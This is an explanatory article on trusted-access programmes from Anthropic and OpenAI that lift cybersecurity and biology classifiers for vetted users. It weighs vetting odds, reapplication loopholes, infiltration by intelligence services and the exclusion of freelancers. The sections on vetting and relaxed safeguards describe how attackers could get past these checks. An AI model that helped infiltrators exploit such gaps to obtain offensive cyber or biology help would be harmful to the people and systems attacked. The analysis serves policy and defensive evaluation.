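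In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and its biology safeguards stay in place. By default it stores members' traffic, and people review the automated flags. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. But an organisation with an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without any storage, which leaves less to review in an investigation.

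OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is open to approved people and organisations at two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Each approval covers a particular project, model and product. Neither an identity check nor Blue access is enough to use OpenAI's specialist models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, customers must also list the network addresses that may use it. OpenAI's thresholds for suspicious activity still apply after approval, and a suspension lasts seven days unless support restores access sooner. OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests for customers whose data it doesn't retain, which is sensible because it won't have their records.

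Biology programmes are younger and narrower. In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers and leave the cybersecurity ones on. By August, according to *Expanding support for scientists*, it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with what Anthropic calls a "refined set of safeguards", which is more permissive for biology. OpenAI is more explicit about its checks. In *Trusted access for biology research*, it asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. In a related scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI accepts only select institutions with service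 agreements and considers their biosafety and security controls.

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos only to invited partners. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of companies that defend critical software, through Project Glasswing. Its successor, Mythos 5, came out in June alongside Fable 5. Anthropic describes the two as the same model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted for Glasswing partners. A US export ban then covered both for weeks. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that when the ban ended, Anthropic could still offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The October tiers opened later Mythos versions to ordinary applicants.

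On the pages that describe these programmes, neither company gives figures for members, refusals or abuse. Without them, outsiders can judge only the design.

### Whether vetting detects the right people

Vetting lowers the odds that an applicant is an attacker by a fixed factor. RAND's stronger check admits 10% of attackers and 90% of honest applicants, so it divides the odds by nine. The weaker check admits 30% and 80%, so it divides them by less than three. If one applicant in 1,000 is an attacker, about one member in 9,000 will be an attacker with the stronger check and one in 2,700 with the weaker.

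Suppose lighter safeguards are worth $10,000 a year to each honest member (an invented figure). They are then worth having if an infiltrator does less than about $90 million of extra harm a year with the stronger check, or $27 million with the weaker one. Nobody has published the real rejection rates, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on them even for ordinary background checks.

Anthropic's checks probably stop most casual criminals, who don't want to show a passport to a company that stores their requests. They should do much less against a foreign intelligence service, which can register a company, wait a year and employ certified testers. The testers' certificates show that they can break into systems, but not that they have good intentions. Organisations also attest to some of their own controls, including staff background checks. Their administrators can then add colleagues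 without a new application, although in the upper two tiers only members of the named team qualify.

In RAND's model, each attacker gets one try. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is fair to someone who uploaded the wrong document. But if a check rejected 90% of attackers each time and the attempts were independent, 27% would get in within three tries. Keeping a record of earlier applications should prevent most of that. Jackson and colleagues suggest that arresting some applicants would deter others, but an AI company can't make arrests by itself.

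Stolen accounts are the AI equivalent of the duped traveller, and Anthropic's design protects well against them. Red Team members need phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins from 15 December 2026, when it stops accepting API keys, the passwords that programs use.

### How much protection the relaxed safeguard had given

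In Anthropic's June tests, which didn't include attempts at evasion, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. An infiltrator who gets past vetting therefore has a large advantage over an ordinary user. The advantage is smaller for someone who already has a reliable way around the classifiers or can do the job with another company's model.

RAND assumes that an attack does the same damage whichever queue the attacker used. This assumption fits the top tiers poorly, because one infiltrator there could get help with attacks on a power grid. The case for lighter checks in those tiers depends on vetting far better than the 90% in RAND's table, and on a strong basic check beneath the classifier, such as the model's own refusals. The limit of 25 users also helps, because reviewers can get to know the work of so few people.

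Reviewing requests later is less effective than blocking them. Reviewers can stop a campaign that takes weeks by suspending the member's account, but suspension comes too late if the member wanted only a single exploit and already has it.

### Whether anyone else gets better screening

An airport officer who doesn't search a vetted traveller can search somebody else. An AI classifier costs so little to run that exempting vetted users saves almost nothing, and vetting them takes staff time. On RAND's terms, then, AI programmes for vetted users start out using more resources than they free.

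These programmes can compensate by freeing reviewers' time. If 3,000 of the 5,000 false flags in the earlier example came from professionals who then joined, precision among everyone else would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%, and reviewers could spend two and a half times as long on each flag. An operator could also keep a stricter threshold for the public, because the people it would hurt most could use the programme instead. An operator has to choose deliberately to pursue either benefit, and neither company has shown that it did.

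A programme for vetted users can be worthwhile even if it catches no extra attackers. Security teams use AI models to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them, and biologists use them to design drugs. RAND did not count these benefits. They are a good reason to offer vetted access, but a company that offers it for this reason should describe the programme as wider access, not better screening.

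### People who can't qualify

AI users who can't qualify for a vetted-user programme may be unable to do the work at all with the best model, whereas passengers without PreCheck can still fly after a longer wait.

Anthropic offers independent security researchers partial access through Defense Access. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying for it after enrolling in OpenAI's programme. But Defense Access doesn't cover writing exploits or attacking a system with its owner's permission, which is how many freelancers earn a living. A new firm with one tester can get Red Team Access only through an accreditation, a credited discovery or similar proof, which it may not have yet even if the tester is skilled. In biology, a student or a scientist between jobs has no institution to vouch for them, so OpenAI's conditions almost automatically exclude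 them.

Location also matters. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) takes into account an organisation's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the capabilities or that a government could compel access. It also applies more caution to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, and even a careful applicant can't remove them by providing better documents. A hospital's security team in a country where these risks are high faces the same attackers as a team in Ohio but has weaker tools.

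Providers can help some of these people without judging them by restricting what they can receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to the model carries the most risk, and that a tool which returns only a suggested patch or a security alert carries much less. Anthropic's Claude Security product follows that principle, using Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code, but at launch only customers on Enterprise plans could use it. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may benefit from a $35 million fund, announced at the same time, that gives Claude credits to organisations that help secure their projects.
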